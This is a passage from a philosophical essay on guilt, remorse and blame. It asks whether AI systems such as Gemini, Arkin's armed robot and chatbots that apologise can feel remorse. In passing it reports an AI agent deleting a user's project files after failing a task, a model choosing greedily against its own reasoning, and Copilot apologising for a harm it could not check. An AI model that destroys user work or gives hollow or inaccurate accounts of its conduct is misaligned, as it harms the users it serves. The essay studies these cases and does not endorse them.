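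The best-known case began when a user left Gemini working on a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* reports that Gemini's text was at first "cautiously optimistic" about its latest repair. As further attempts failed, Gemini wrote that it would soon be free from its torment, and later that it was going to have a breakdown. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and all possible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, by PC Gamer's (2025) count.

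Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was not having that bad a day. Windows Central, citing Ars Technica, quotes a Google DeepMind spokesperson as saying that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini's traffic and that the company had already released updates to address it. Google's response makes it unlikely that users invented the episode, though screenshots can't show how typical the outputs were. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that users who asked Gemini about its feelings got the reply that it had none and that this was just a bug. That denial is no better evidence about Gemini's feelings than the self-abuse, since the same network produced both.

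A loop explains part of what happened. A model continues its own text, so one insult makes the next more likely. But this doesn't explain why the model repeated insults rather than something else, such as a line of code.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) provide better evidence in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told the models that their answers were wrong. Another model then scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, over 70% of the conversations with the largest version of Google's Gemma scored 5 or more. Gemini also expressed more distress than other developers' models, which reached that score less than 1% of the time. The distress therefore appears well before a model enters anything like an endless loop.

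To find out where the distress came from, Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma and two models from other developers with the same networks before their training as assistants. The earlier versions were similarly likely to express distress, but the later training made Gemma more likely to do so and the other two less likely. The researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to prefer the calm reply in each pair, and the share of high-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Measurements inside the network suggested that this weakened the internal emotional patterns as well as the emotional language. But when the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of a very distressed reply, it continued in the same way 38% of the time. They say their evidence can't settle whether the outputs reflect coherent internal states, role-play or a learned pattern. They could not inspect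 or retrain Gemini, so its outputs may have a different cause.

None of this amounts to self-harm. The deleted files were part of a user's project, so the user lost them. The insults did not damage Gemini's weights, and they probably did not damage the character either. Such an output would be self-harm rather than a malfunction only if it damaged something of the system's own, the system represented it as doing so, and that representation helped explain why the system produced it.

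Researchers could test for this. Suppose an agent keeps its own memory in one file and a stranger's notes in another, and deletes a file after failing at a task. Researchers could swap the files' labels, or tell the agent that a backup exists. If it deleted whichever file it took to be its own memory, and only when it believed the loss was permanent, a simple fault would be an unlikely explanation. As in the experiments on guilt, they could also give the agent a way to repair the harm it had done, to see whether it then left its memory alone. Programmers have already written simulated agents that take a penalty for guilt, but those agents do so because a rule requires it.

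A language model could pass these tests by imitating guilty people in stories, so it would also matter whether the agent protected its memory when nothing had gone wrong, for instance by giving up another goal to keep it. If it never protected its memory in this way, deleting the memory would be like cancelling an interview for a job that Dan didn't want.

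## Remorse and what it does for a responsible person

When Dan cancelled the interview that night, he felt bad about the message and was thinking about what he deserved. He still felt bad when he apologised to Ines the next day, but by then he was thinking about what he had done to her. People can feel bad about what they have done in several ways. Some philosophers think that a person incapable of remorse could not be responsible at all.

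### The lorry driver

In *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. In Sussman's retelling in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014), the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him.

Anyone who hears about the accident can regret that it happened, but the driver also feels pain at the thought that he killed the child. Williams called this pain "agent-regret". A passenger in the cab might be just as shaken, but she can't feel agent-regret about the death because she didn't cause it. Williams observed that people would try to comfort the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault, but would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. The driver may also want to do something for the family himself, even if an insurer has already paid them. People can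 feel agent-regret about smaller things too. Prospect's *what football can teach us about the philosophy of regret* gives the example of a careful goalkeeper who stumbles on loose turf and lets in a goal.

Sussman asks whether agent-regret is rational, since the driver seems to reproach himself for something he isn't morally responsible for. He would be mistaken to think he was at fault, but he can feel agent-regret while knowing that he drove well, which is why *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* distinguishes it from guilt. Although he isn't to blame, he did kill a child, and it would be strange if this meant no more to him than to someone who read about it in a newspaper. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* reports David Enoch's suggestion that people may even feel something similar when their country or their relatives do something terrible. So the fact that someone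 feels awful about a harm is poor evidence that he is to blame for it.

Now suppose the driver was reading a text message and would otherwise have stopped in time. He did wrong, so he has reason to feel guilty, and he may also be ashamed. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* describes the view of the psychologists June Tangney and Ronda Dearing that guilty people feel bad about what they did, while ashamed people feel bad about what they are. Because changing oneself is harder than changing one's behaviour, they expect ashamed people to hide or lash out, and guilty people to apologise and make amends.

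*Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* draws the distinction differently, holding that an ashamed person sees himself as lacking the power to live up to his ideals, while a guilty person sees himself as having the power and willingness to do harm. The driver is hard to classify on this account because he was willing to put other people at risk but not to hurt them. He may well feel both emotions, and *When style meets strategy* notes that recent researchers treat them as overlapping.

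Remorse is directed at the person one has wronged. If the driver reads messages at the wheel but hurts nobody, he can feel guilty, but he has no victim to feel remorse towards. The philosopher Gabriele Taylor treats guilt as a concern with oneself and remorse as a concern with others. Raimond Gaita sees no significant difference between them as long as the guilty person is pained by the wrong he did. *Remorse* (Fetterolf, 2014) examines Gaita's account at length. Gaita seems right about guilt at its best, but Dan's guilt on the night he cancelled the interview was mostly about himself. The table shows how the driver's thoughts might differ.

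| Feeling | What the driver might think | Is it apt only if he was at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | It's terrible that a child died. | No |
| Agent-regret | I killed a child. | No |
| Guilt | I did wrong by reading that message. | Yes |
| Shame | I'm the kind of man who would do that. | Not always |
| Remorse | I took that boy's life from him. | Yes, on the usual view |

### From recognition to resolve

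The driver can't feel remorse without recognising both the boy and the wrong done to him. Gaita thinks that a wrongdoer has to see his victim as an irreplaceable human being. He gives the example of an American slave owner who knows that his slaves are physically human but doesn't see them as irreplaceable individuals. This man might feel remorse for raping a white woman but not for raping a slave, because he can't make sense of the idea that a slave could suffer that kind of wrong.

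Gaita also distinguishes the natural harm a victim suffers from its moral significance. Fetterolf points out that someone whose leg was broken by an attacker may have the same fracture as someone who slipped, but he has also been assaulted. A burglary victim may still feel unsafe at home after an insurer has replaced everything the burglar took. Similarly, Ines was embarrassed in front of the other cooks, but Dan had also betrayed her confidence. If he regretted only her embarrassment, he would not have understood what he did to her.

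Remorse is painful, and for Gaita the pain is part of how the wrongdoer recognises the wrong. A driver who is miserable only because he might go to prison isn't remorseful. Fetterolf compares remorse to mourning, because both involve sustained attention to something terrible and can return long after they seem to have passed.

The driver also wishes he could undo what he did. He can't, and although he can help the boy's parents, he can't make it up to the boy. Dan can repair more of the harm he did, by telling the other cooks that he was wrong and asking Ines what she needs. Finally, a remorseful person resolves to act differently. The driver might decide to keep his phone out of the cab. A driver who had merely paid a large fine might decide the same, but he would have less reason to keep to it where there were no police.

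Gaita's main example is a Dutch woman who hid three Jews in her home during the Second World War. When she joined a plot to assassinate Hitler, she decided that sheltering them put the plot at too much risk, and they had to leave. They were soon captured and then murdered in a concentration camp. In a television interview after the war, she said that she hated Hitler above all for making her a murderess.

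She had not murdered anyone, and few people would blame her. Gaita nevertheless thinks that her remark expresses clear-sighted remorse, because she saw how terrible it was for those three people that she had sent them away. Unlike the first lorry driver, she chose to do what led to the deaths, and she knew it was dangerous for the people she sent away. So although one could object that remorse should be accurate and that the Nazis were the murderers, she could reasonably think both that she had decided correctly and that she had done something terrible to them. Fetterolf argues that moral philosophers have defined remorse too narrowly by restricting it to blameworthy acts, and that they will no longer need the label "agent-regret" once they have a broader idea of remorse. But we would still need to distinguish the woman, the careful driver and the careless driver, because only the careless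 driver clearly owes an apology for a wrong.

Gaita complains that moral theories lose sight of the victim. He parodies them by imagining a remorseful person who cries, "My God what have I done? I have ruined my best chances of flourishing." The parody isn't entirely fair, since a theory can explain why an act is wrong without describing what the wrongdoer should think about. But Gaita's complaint does apply to Dan, whose thoughts on the night he cancelled his interview left out his victim.

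Gaita also thinks that remorse isolates people in a way that shame and regret do not. Someone ashamed of her cowardice may take comfort in knowing that most people are cowards sometimes. A remorseful person rejects this sort of comfort, because other people's guilt doesn't change what she did to her victim. Gaita calls this the "radical singularity" of remorse. He regards self-absorption, including self-hatred and self-pity, as a corruption of remorse, though the two can look alike. Fetterolf objects that Gaita never explains how remorse can both isolate someone and fix her attention on somebody else. She proposes treating remorse as an emotion that relates two people, whose content is roughly "what I have done to you". This seems right, and it suggests that we can test whether someone's remorse has become corrupt by asking whether he is still thinking about the person he wronged.

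### Blame as a demand for remorse

One argument that responsible people must be capable of remorse starts from what people do when they blame someone. Gary Watson, who held that moral demands make sense only if their target can understand them, described resentment as an incipient form of communication. Michael McKenna developed this idea in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), which compares blame to a turn in a conversation. Dan's message shows Ines how little he respects her, and she responds by resenting him. Dan can then reply with an excuse, a defence or an apology.

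Coleen Macnamara argues in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* (2015) that resentment has the function of getting the wrongdoer to recognise his wrong, feel guilty and make amends. It has this function even if the victim never expresses it, just as a letter is a message even if nobody posts it. Carlsson, in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, cites similar claims by Miranda Fricker and Gideon Rosen. Fricker thinks the point of blaming someone is to inspire remorse. Rosen remarks that a wrongdoer who cheerfully promises to do better but shows no remorse frustrates a desire implicit in the victim's resentment.

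The argument can be put in three steps:

1. To blame someone is to address a demand to him that he should take up in remorse.
2. It makes sense to address a demand only to someone who is able to take it up.
3. So it makes sense to blame only someone who is capable of remorse.

People can be aptly angry with the dead and the unrepentant, but this is a weak objection to Macnamara's view, because the dead were once capable of remorse and the unrepentant may still be. Macnamara can also reply that something can have a function it fails to perform, as when a letter meant to be read is delivered to an empty house.

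Matthew Talbert has a stronger objection. He argues that people who can't grasp moral reasons can still show a disregard for others that warrants resentment. He also thinks that people can blame a wrongdoer to protest, with no hope of changing him. A victim who denounces a committed racist affirms that she deserves better treatment, whether or not he ever understands this. Carlsson replies that protest can be worthwhile even against people who aren't blameworthy, so the value of protesting against someone doesn't show that he is blameworthy. Carlsson seems right, but the argument from demands has a problem even if blame is always a demand.

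Suppose a drug has left the careless driver unable to feel painful emotions. He still understands that he killed a boy who had as much right to live as anyone, and he admits this to the parents without making excuses. He gives up driving and asks what he can do for them. They might find his calm hard to bear, and Rosen would say that their resentment remains frustrated. But it would be odd for them to conclude that they were wrong to demand anything of him, since he has understood their demand and done almost everything they could ask. So the demand makes sense if he can acknowledge what he did and act accordingly, even if he can't feel pain over it.

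Gaita would doubt that the driver fully understands what he did, because Gaita thinks understanding a wrong is inseparable from being moved by it. The drug might not have made the driver forget anything, but Gaita could answer that the driver is relying on an understanding he acquired when he could still feel remorse. So the example doesn't show that someone who had never felt remorse could understand wrongs as well as the driver does.

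### Deserving to feel guilty

Another argument starts from what wrongdoers deserve. In *Some Theses on Desert* (2013), Randolph Clarke explores the idea that a guilty person deserves to feel guilty, at the right time and to the right degree. This claim is modest, and he points out that it doesn't imply that anyone deserves eternal torment. Clarke thinks that people deserve to feel guilty because they are blameworthy. Carlsson reverses this explanation and argues that being blameworthy consists in deserving to feel guilty.

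Carlsson reaches this view by rejecting two others. One is that a person is blameworthy if it is fitting to resent him, which means roughly that he showed ill will. Peter Graham defends this view with a case in which Adam passes a window and sees Sam being tortured. Adam can't help Sam, but he smiles with delight. Graham thinks Sam's resentment is fitting even though Adam can't control the smile. Carlsson replies that this leaves open whether Sam may express his resentment, which could hurt Adam. He gives the example of Phineas Gage, whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. If Gage made a cruel joke, he couldn't object to the judgment that he meant it cruelly, but he might fairly object to a scolding.

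The other view is that a blameworthy person deserves a sanction, such as hearing other people's resentment. Carlsson imagines John and Paul, who have committed equally serious crimes. When people condemn them, John is overcome with guilt, while Paul, who seldom feels guilty, shrugs it off. They have received the same sanction, but Carlsson thinks Paul hasn't got what he deserves. A bully may even feel proud when his victim expresses resentment. But a person can't feel guilty without being pained by what he did. Carlsson concludes that John and Paul deserve the same amount of guilt, and so the same amount of pain.

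If nobody deserves to suffer for what they can't control, this would also explain why people aren't to blame for it. Suppose someone spikes Jones's drink and Jones makes an appalling racist remark. He may well feel embarrassed or ashamed afterwards, and these feelings would be fitting. But Carlsson doesn't think Jones deserves them, and Jones doesn't deserve to feel guilty either.

In a later paper, *Deserved Guilt and Blameworthiness over Time*, Carlsson argues that wrongdoers become less blameworthy once they have felt the guilt they deserve. If two people did equally bad things and only one has felt guilty since, the other now seems more to blame. Some philosophers would explain this by saying that guilt is a sign that the wrongdoer has overcome the flaw behind the act. But Carlsson points out that someone who removed the flaw with a pill, just to avoid blame, would still seem blameworthy.

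Even if being blameworthy is deserving to feel guilty, someone who can't feel guilty might still be blameworthy. Ruling this out requires assuming that people can deserve only what they are able to receive, which is doubtful. A firefighter who dies in a rescue can deserve thanks that she will never hear. Carlsson accepts that Paul deserves guilt that he is unlikely to feel. Carlsson does exempt people who can't recognise moral reasons, but that inability is different from being unable to feel guilty.

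Someone might reply that the firefighter could at least have heard the thanks if she had lived, whereas it makes no sense to say that a stone deserves to feel guilty. But a stone deserves nothing because it hasn't done anything wrong, so we would need another reason to say the same about someone who knowingly did wrong. One possible reason comes from Carlsson's view that if a wrongdoer deserves guilt, other people have some reason to make him feel it, which they can't do if he is incapable of guilt. But they can't do it to a dead man either. Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, argues that people become less blameworthy as they receive the moral harm they deserve, even long after they have died. If so, the dead can be blameworthy even though they can't feel guilty.

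Carlsson's later paper raises a different problem for someone who can't feel guilty. Taken strictly, it implies that the drugged driver would remain just as blameworthy even if he spent the rest of his life making amends to the boy's parents. This seems too harsh. More plausibly, he still owes them something he can't give, but his amends count in his favour.

Portmore argues in *Deserving to Suffer* that wrongdoers owe it to their victims to hold themselves accountable, to show them proper regard, and to appreciate the wrong they did, and that they can do these things only by feeling guilty. The drugged driver seems to have done much of this already, so Portmore would have to explain exactly what is missing. If the driver does still owe the parents guilt, he is like a bankrupt who can't pay a debt but still owes it, so his failure to feel guilty would not show that he isn't responsible.

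### The case against remorse

Some philosophers think people would be better off without remorse. In the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza writes that someone who repents of what he has done is twice wretched, because a bad desire overcomes him first and sadness afterwards. He thought of sadness as a loss of power, so someone who repents has less strength to do better than if he simply understood his mistake. Spinoza also thought people repent only of what they believe they did freely, and that they believe they acted freely because they don't know what caused their actions.

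Even so, he didn't recommend that everyone stop repenting. He admitted that people rarely live by reason, and that when they don't, repentance does more good than harm. He thought people who feel it are easier to guide towards a reasonable life, and that a crowd that feels neither shame nor fear is dangerous.

Rüdiger Bittner defends a similar view in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?* (1992). By regret he means pain at having done something bad, so his argument applies to guilt and remorse as well. He thinks this pain only adds a second misery to the first. Dan can see that the message was cruel, apologise and keep his temper in future, and it isn't obvious what he would gain by also suffering over it. His suffering does not in itself help Ines, and it led him to throw away a job he wanted.

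Defenders of remorse can answer that it is good in itself as well as for what it achieves. Carlsson reports two of Clarke's reasons for thinking this about guilt: the guilty person recognises an important truth about himself, and his pain expresses moral concern. Grief doesn't help the dead, but few parents would want their children to feel nothing after losing them. Similarly, if Dan felt nothing about having hurt Ines, she might reasonably wonder how much he cared.

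Bittner could reply that Dan can show his concern by what he does for her, and that it would be cruel to want him to suffer as well. The comparison with grief also doesn't justify the suffering that Dan inflicted on himself. Someone who cares about another person will plausibly be pained by having wronged her, but this pain comes with caring and isn't a punishment he must undergo. Nietzsche attacked remorse even more fiercely than Bittner did, and Gaita answers that Nietzsche brilliantly described the corruptions of remorse but mistook them for remorse itself.

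If Bittner is right, a perfectly reasonable wrongdoer would put things right and feel no remorse. She would still be responsible, like someone too rational to get angry. She might be capable of remorse without feeling it, so Bittner's view doesn't refute the claim that responsible people must have this capacity. But it would be surprising if responsibility depended on being able to feel something that people never have good reason to feel.

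### Guilt and later behaviour

Spinoza and Bittner are partly making a psychological claim, that people can learn from their wrongs without being pained by them. In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) studied whether guilt and shame predict what people do after leaving jail. They assessed 476 inmates soon after they entered jail and interviewed 332 of them again a year after release. They measured reoffending using official arrest records and former inmates' own reports of crimes for which they had not been caught.

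Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in that year. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, apparently because it had two opposite effects. Inmates more prone to shame were more likely to blame other people for their troubles, and inmates who blamed others were more likely to reoffend. But among inmates who blamed others to the same extent, those more prone to shame were less likely to reoffend. This complicates the idea that guilt is useful and shame is harmful. In other work with offenders, Tangney and Stuewig concluded that some shame is better than no capacity for self-criticism.

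Research on addiction gives similar results. *A Mediation Moderation Model between Self-Evaluative Emotions and Relapse Rate* describes a long-term study in which guilt-prone people used less alcohol and fewer other drugs in young adulthood, and another in which guilt-prone alcoholics were more willing to change. In all these studies, though, people differed in many ways besides their proneness to guilt. For example, someone with a stable family might be both more prone to guilt and less likely to reoffend or drink, and researchers can only partly allow for such differences.

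*Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* describes an experiment, which can get closer to causes, in which Conway and Peetz asked people to recall something immoral they had done. People who thought about the act in specific terms were then more inclined to do good, as if to make up for it. Those who thought about it abstractly tended to act consistently with their past behaviour. This fits Gaita's idea that a remorseful person attends to what he did to a particular victim. Dan might do better to think about the moment Ines read his message than about what a bad boss he is. But doing good in general isn't the same as making amends, and people can feel better about themselves after helping a stranger without doing anything for the person they wronged.

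Tangney's guilt questionnaires measure a readiness to repair harm along with guilt. They describe everyday situations and ask people how likely they would be to react in various ways. In one, you break something at work and hide it, and the answer that counts as guilt is to feel anxious and think that you need to fix it or get someone else to. Somebody could agree with this mainly because she would want to fix it, whether or not she would feel much pain. It would hardly be surprising if people who are ready to repair harm also commit fewer crimes, so Bittner could accept all these findings and say that the readiness explains them and the pain adds nothing. To test this, researchers would have to measure the two separately and see whether people who acknowledge a wrong and repair it without much distress are any more likely to repeat it.

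## Guilt, remorse and apology in machines

If the restaurant's chat system had posted the message about Ines, it could also have written her an apology by the next morning, probably a more polished one than Dan's. Ines would want to know whether it was sincere. Dan apologised because he felt remorse. The drugged driver could feel no remorse, but he could still acknowledge what he had done to the boy. It is harder to say what a machine's apology could express.

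### Sparrow on remorse

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that a machine can't face a moral decision as its own, because nobody can make sense of the idea that it feels remorse. He draws on Gaita's view of remorse as a pained recognition of what one has done to a particular person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral decision belongs to the particular person who has to make it.
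2. A decision belongs to someone in this way only if it makes sense to think that she might feel remorse about it.
3. It makes sense to attribute remorse only where people can distinguish real remorse from false.
4. People can draw this distinction only among creatures that have expressive bodies and faces and share a life with them.
5. Machines don't meet this condition, so no moral decision belongs to a machine.

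Sparrow uses a story to support the idea that moral decisions are personal. Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years with a poorer quality of life. Adam can't decide, so he consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

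Sparrow thinks Adam is shallow and foolish. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost, and Charles, who lets a good garage decide how to fix his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. If the advice they receive turns out to be wrong, they can console themselves that they did the sensible thing. Adam can't, because he remains responsible for the decision. If he later feels remorse, it will be about his decision, not the app's calculation. This doesn't make ethics a matter of opinion, since Adam can still decide wrongly.

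Sparrow says that for a machine to be in Adam's position, we would have to understand how guilt could blight its life or forgiveness transform it, and be able to pity it for having become a wrongdoer. We can call its remorse genuine only if we can also imagine it being fake. We don't usually infer from evidence that another person is sorry. We see it in their face, and we know enough about their life to notice when something is wrong. Sparrow argues that no amount of output from a machine could remove the doubt about whether the output matched anything inside it. If nothing could count as the difference between real and false remorse in a machine, the word "remorse" has no use there.

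Sparrow is right that Adam can't pass his decision to an app, but Sparrow's condition on remorse is more doubtful. Suppose Dan had moved to another city and written to Ines. She couldn't see his face, but she could notice whether he named what he had done, had also written to the other cooks, and kept her secret at his next job. These signs depend on what he does over time, and a machine could show them or fail to. Sparrow could answer that they are signs of remorse only because Dan is the sort of creature that can be sorry. This is a fair answer, but it relies on a conviction about human beings in general and gives Dan's face little role in distinguishing real remorse from false. Faces aren't especially reliable for this anyway, since charming liars can fool people.

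Researchers also have evidence about a machine besides its output. They can examine and change a language model's internal activity, which Ines can't do with Dan. This might show that an apology came from a state that works like remorse, though not that the model felt anything. Sparrow would presumably say that the doubt remains. But a doubt we can't settle usually leaves open what is true. To conclude that machines can't have remorse, rather than just that we could never tell whether they do, he needs the Wittgensteinian view that the concept depends on how we recognise remorse in one another. Someone who rejects that view can accept most of what he says about faces and still think that a machine might be sorry.

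Sparrow concludes that designers and users make all the moral decisions involved in using AI, and that one or both become responsible even for what they couldn't foresee. This seems to conflict with his 2007 argument that it could be unfair to blame either a robot's programmers or its commander. He might reconcile the two by saying that people take on this responsibility when they knowingly deploy a machine whose decisions they can't predict.

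### Gogoshin's reply

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees that ethics is more than a set of rules but thinks Sparrow gives up on machines too soon. She retells Adam's story with an AI called Hal, which has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is distraught and running out of time, and he considers tossing a coin. He realises that nobody knows his father better than he does and nobody knows him better than Hal, so he asks Hal for advice. He knows he will have to live with the decision whatever Hal says.

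This Adam doesn't seem shallow, so it can't always be foolish to take moral advice from a machine. But the example doesn't affect Sparrow's main point about decisions, because Gogoshin agrees that the responsibility is still Adam's. Hal also doesn't need any values of its own. It may be a good adviser in the way an old diary might be, by reminding Adam what he cares about.

Gogoshin points out that people usually do wrong because they are weak-willed, impulsive, selfish or inattentive, and less often because they don't know what is right. She thinks a machine might follow its own ethical advice more reliably than a human would. Language models give some reason to doubt this natural expectation. In the experiment by Schmied and colleagues, a model often reasoned correctly and then made a greedy choice anyway.

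Gogoshin's reply on remorse is more promising. She grants that remorse seems essential to a moral disposition in people. People avoid some acts because they imagine how guilty they would feel, remorse punishes and reforms them when they act badly, and others trust them partly because they show it. The capacity for remorse may also be tied to empathy, which may be how people come to know and care about what is right. But this describes how morality works in people. Gogoshin says that something other than a person could perhaps detect what matters morally and be moved by it without being able to feel remorse.

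She doesn't describe such a machine, and Sparrow could ask what "moved" means if the machine feels nothing. Still, Sparrow needs to show that remorse is necessary, and the facts about human beings don't show this. The drugged driver could acknowledge a wrong without the pain, but he had been able to feel remorse before. Trying to build such a machine is one way to find out whether anything could learn to acknowledge a wrong without ever having felt remorse.

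### A robot that loses its weapons

Arkin planned to give his armed robot a form of guilt, but no anger. *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), which he wrote with Patrick Ulam, describes how the guilt would work. Before the robot fires, it estimates how much harm it will do to civilians and their property. If the actual harm is worse than the estimate, a number representing guilt goes up. When the number passes a set threshold, the robot can no longer use a certain class of weapon, and at the maximum it can't use any. The number doesn't fall during the mission.

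Suppose that each unexpected civilian death adds 10 to the robot's guilt, and that it loses its bombs at 15 and its other weapons at 40. (These numbers are invented.)

| Strike | Deaths expected | Actual deaths | Guilt afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 10 | None |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 20 | Loses its bombs |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 20 | None |

The robot has killed six civilians, but its guilt number counts only the two deaths it didn't expect. This makes some sense as engineering, because another part of Arkin's design is supposed to forbid strikes whose expected harm is out of proportion to their military value. The guilt number is for a different problem, that the robot's estimates may be too optimistic. If the robot keeps underestimating the harm it does, there should be fewer weapons it can use.

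The robot's number makes less sense as guilt. The Dutch woman who sent three people away from her house knew the danger she was putting them in, and this made her remorse worse. But the robot would have registered nothing if its forecast had been correct. Its number also isn't about anyone in particular, since it would be the same whoever had died, and it gives the robot no reason to help the survivors.

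The design captures one part of remorse, since a remorseful person resolves to act differently and the robot acts differently. But the driver keeps his phone out of the cab because he understands what happened to the boy. The robot's weapons would switch off in the same way if the programmers had called the number "temperature". Arkin and Ulam wanted the effect of guilt on behaviour, and for that the robot doesn't need to feel guilt.

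### Guilt as a cost

Arkin's robot has guilt because its designers put it there. Guilt would be less likely to last among machines that copy whatever works best for other machines, because it puts whoever has it at a disadvantage. Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that guilt evolved in people because it makes cheating less attractive and so brings the benefits of cooperation. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, tested a version of this idea in simulations.

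Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2. Each player is therefore better off by 1 in that round if she defects, whatever the partner does, but both gain 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. The agents play ten rounds with each partner and tend to copy the strategies of more successful agents.

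Some agents defect without guilt. Others lose some of their payoff when they feel guilty for defecting, and some of these reform, defecting in the first round and cooperating from then on. An always-guilty agent feels guilty whenever it defects. A conditionally guilty agent doesn't feel guilty if its partner also defects without guilt. In each round in which it defects, the conditionally guilty agent also loses some payoff for keeping track of its partner's guilt.

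Suppose guilt lowers an agent's payoff by 2 and keeping track lowers it by 0.1. The table shows the total payoff over ten rounds for each agent in the left-hand column against each type of partner.

| | Guiltless defector | Always-guilty reformer | Conditionally guilty reformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiltless defector | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Always-guilty reformer | −11 | 7 | 7 |
| Conditionally guilty reformer | −1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

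An always-guilty reformer does terribly against a guiltless defector. It pays 2 for its guilt after the first round, then loses 1 in each of the other nine by cooperating with a partner that never cooperates back. A conditionally guilty reformer sees that its partner feels nothing, so it keeps defecting and loses only the cost of keeping track. Two conditionally guilty reformers do well together:

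0 − 2 − 0.1 + (9 × 1) = 6.9

In an even mix of guiltless defectors and conditionally guilty reformers, the reformers earn more on average, so their strategy tends to spread. Once nearly everyone has it, an always-guilty reformer earns slightly more because it avoids the payoff deduction for keeping track of others. If the always-guilty agents then take over, a guiltless defector can earn 18 from each of them, and the cycle starts again.

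If the guilt cost is below the cost of cooperating, which is 1, an agent gains by feeling guilty and continuing to defect. With a guilt cost of 0.5, an agent that feels guilty in every round but never reforms still earns 18 − 5 = 13 against a conditionally guilty reformer. At a guilt cost of 2, it would earn 18 − 20 = −2. But a high guilt cost also causes a problem. Agents that cooperate from the start never incur it, so they begin to do better than the reformers, and guiltless defectors then exploit these cooperators.

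When any of 100 agents could meet any other, conditional guilt was most common at a guilt penalty of about 1, and only if keeping track of guilt reduced payoffs very little. Unconditional guilt didn't survive. Both kinds of guilt did better when agents interacted only with their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, conditional guilt dominated at guilt penalties from about 1 to 8, as long as keeping track reduced payoffs by no more than 0.1. In networks of 1,000 agents where a few had very many connections, unconditional guilt also became common if cooperating gave the partner 4 instead of 2. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), the journal version of the study, explains that guilty agents survive by clustering, which protects them from exploiters.

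These results concern which dispositions can last in a group. They don't show that guilt helps an agent improve, since a reformer in the simulation switches to cooperation only because its strategy requires it. The cost affects whether others copy the strategy, not the reformer's own decision. So the results don't undermine Bittner's view that people can reform without being pained by what they did.

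Guilt that depends on the other party's guilt is also an odd sort of guilt. Dan has reason to feel guilty about the message whether or not Ines feels bad about the walnuts. In the simulation, waiting to see whether a partner feels guilty is a sensible defence against exploitation, but someone who did this in real life would seem to be bargaining.

The simulated agents can't fake guilt. If one could look guilty without losing any payoff and then keep defecting, it would earn 18 from every conditionally guilty reformer, and guilt would no longer protect anyone. Sparrow is therefore right that it matters whether others can distinguish real guilt from false, even among very simple machines. In the simulation, a guilty agent loses some of its payoff, and that loss marks its guilt as real, so it doesn't need a face to show it. A language model, however, can produce all the words of a guilty person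 while giving up almost nothing.

### Whether a chatbot can apologise

In October 2024, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost him $130. Although nothing in the conversation allowed Copilot to check his complaint, it replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that his trust was important to it.

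*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) compares messages like this with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. Smith lists twelve features. Among other things, the person apologising gets the facts right, accepts blame for something he really did, and names the moral principle he broke. He treats the victim as a moral agent, commits himself to not doing it again, means what he says, and feels sorrow or guilt. Dan's apology to Ines has most of these features, while a recorded apology to callers on hold has hardly any. Smith intends his list as an ideal, so an apology can fall short of it and still be genuine.

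Magnus and colleagues therefore argue separately that chatbots can't apologise at all. Apologising is an act, like giving a verdict in court, and it requires a speaker who can think of an act as her own. A chatbot writes "I" because people write "I" in the text it learned from. When someone says "I am angry", you learn that he is angry, not that you are. Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots lack the self-awareness needed to keep track of this difference.

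They also argue that an apology repairs a relationship only if each party can see the other as answerable and able to change. A chatbot may remember nothing after the conversation ends, in which case it can't keep a promise to do better. It is also likely to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did this might be trying to keep the peace, but others wouldn't take his apologies as admissions of wrongdoing.

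Users could perhaps pretend that a chatbot is apologising, but Magnus and colleagues argue that they would learn nothing about the world from this and would only add to a fiction about the chatbot. By contrast, some philosophers think people already learn about the world by pretending that a reliable chatbot is telling them things. Stargazers do something similar when they talk about Orion's belt to find the right stars, without believing that there is a hunter in the sky.

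The argument about the word "I" is hard to assess, since children also learn the word from other people, and chatbots usually manage to swap "I" and "you" correctly. Magnus and colleagues can say that this skill isn't self-awareness, but then they need to explain what else self-awareness involves. Their points about memory and indiscriminate apology are clearer, but a developer might fix those faults. Harland and colleagues have already proposed an agent that identifies when it has behaved undesirably, apologises, and adapts its later behaviour to the user's preferences.

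Magnus and colleagues allow that users could learn something about the world from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. They still think such a chatbot would feel no remorse and take no responsibility. But researchers can measure whether a machine's apology carries any information.

### The apologies users prefer

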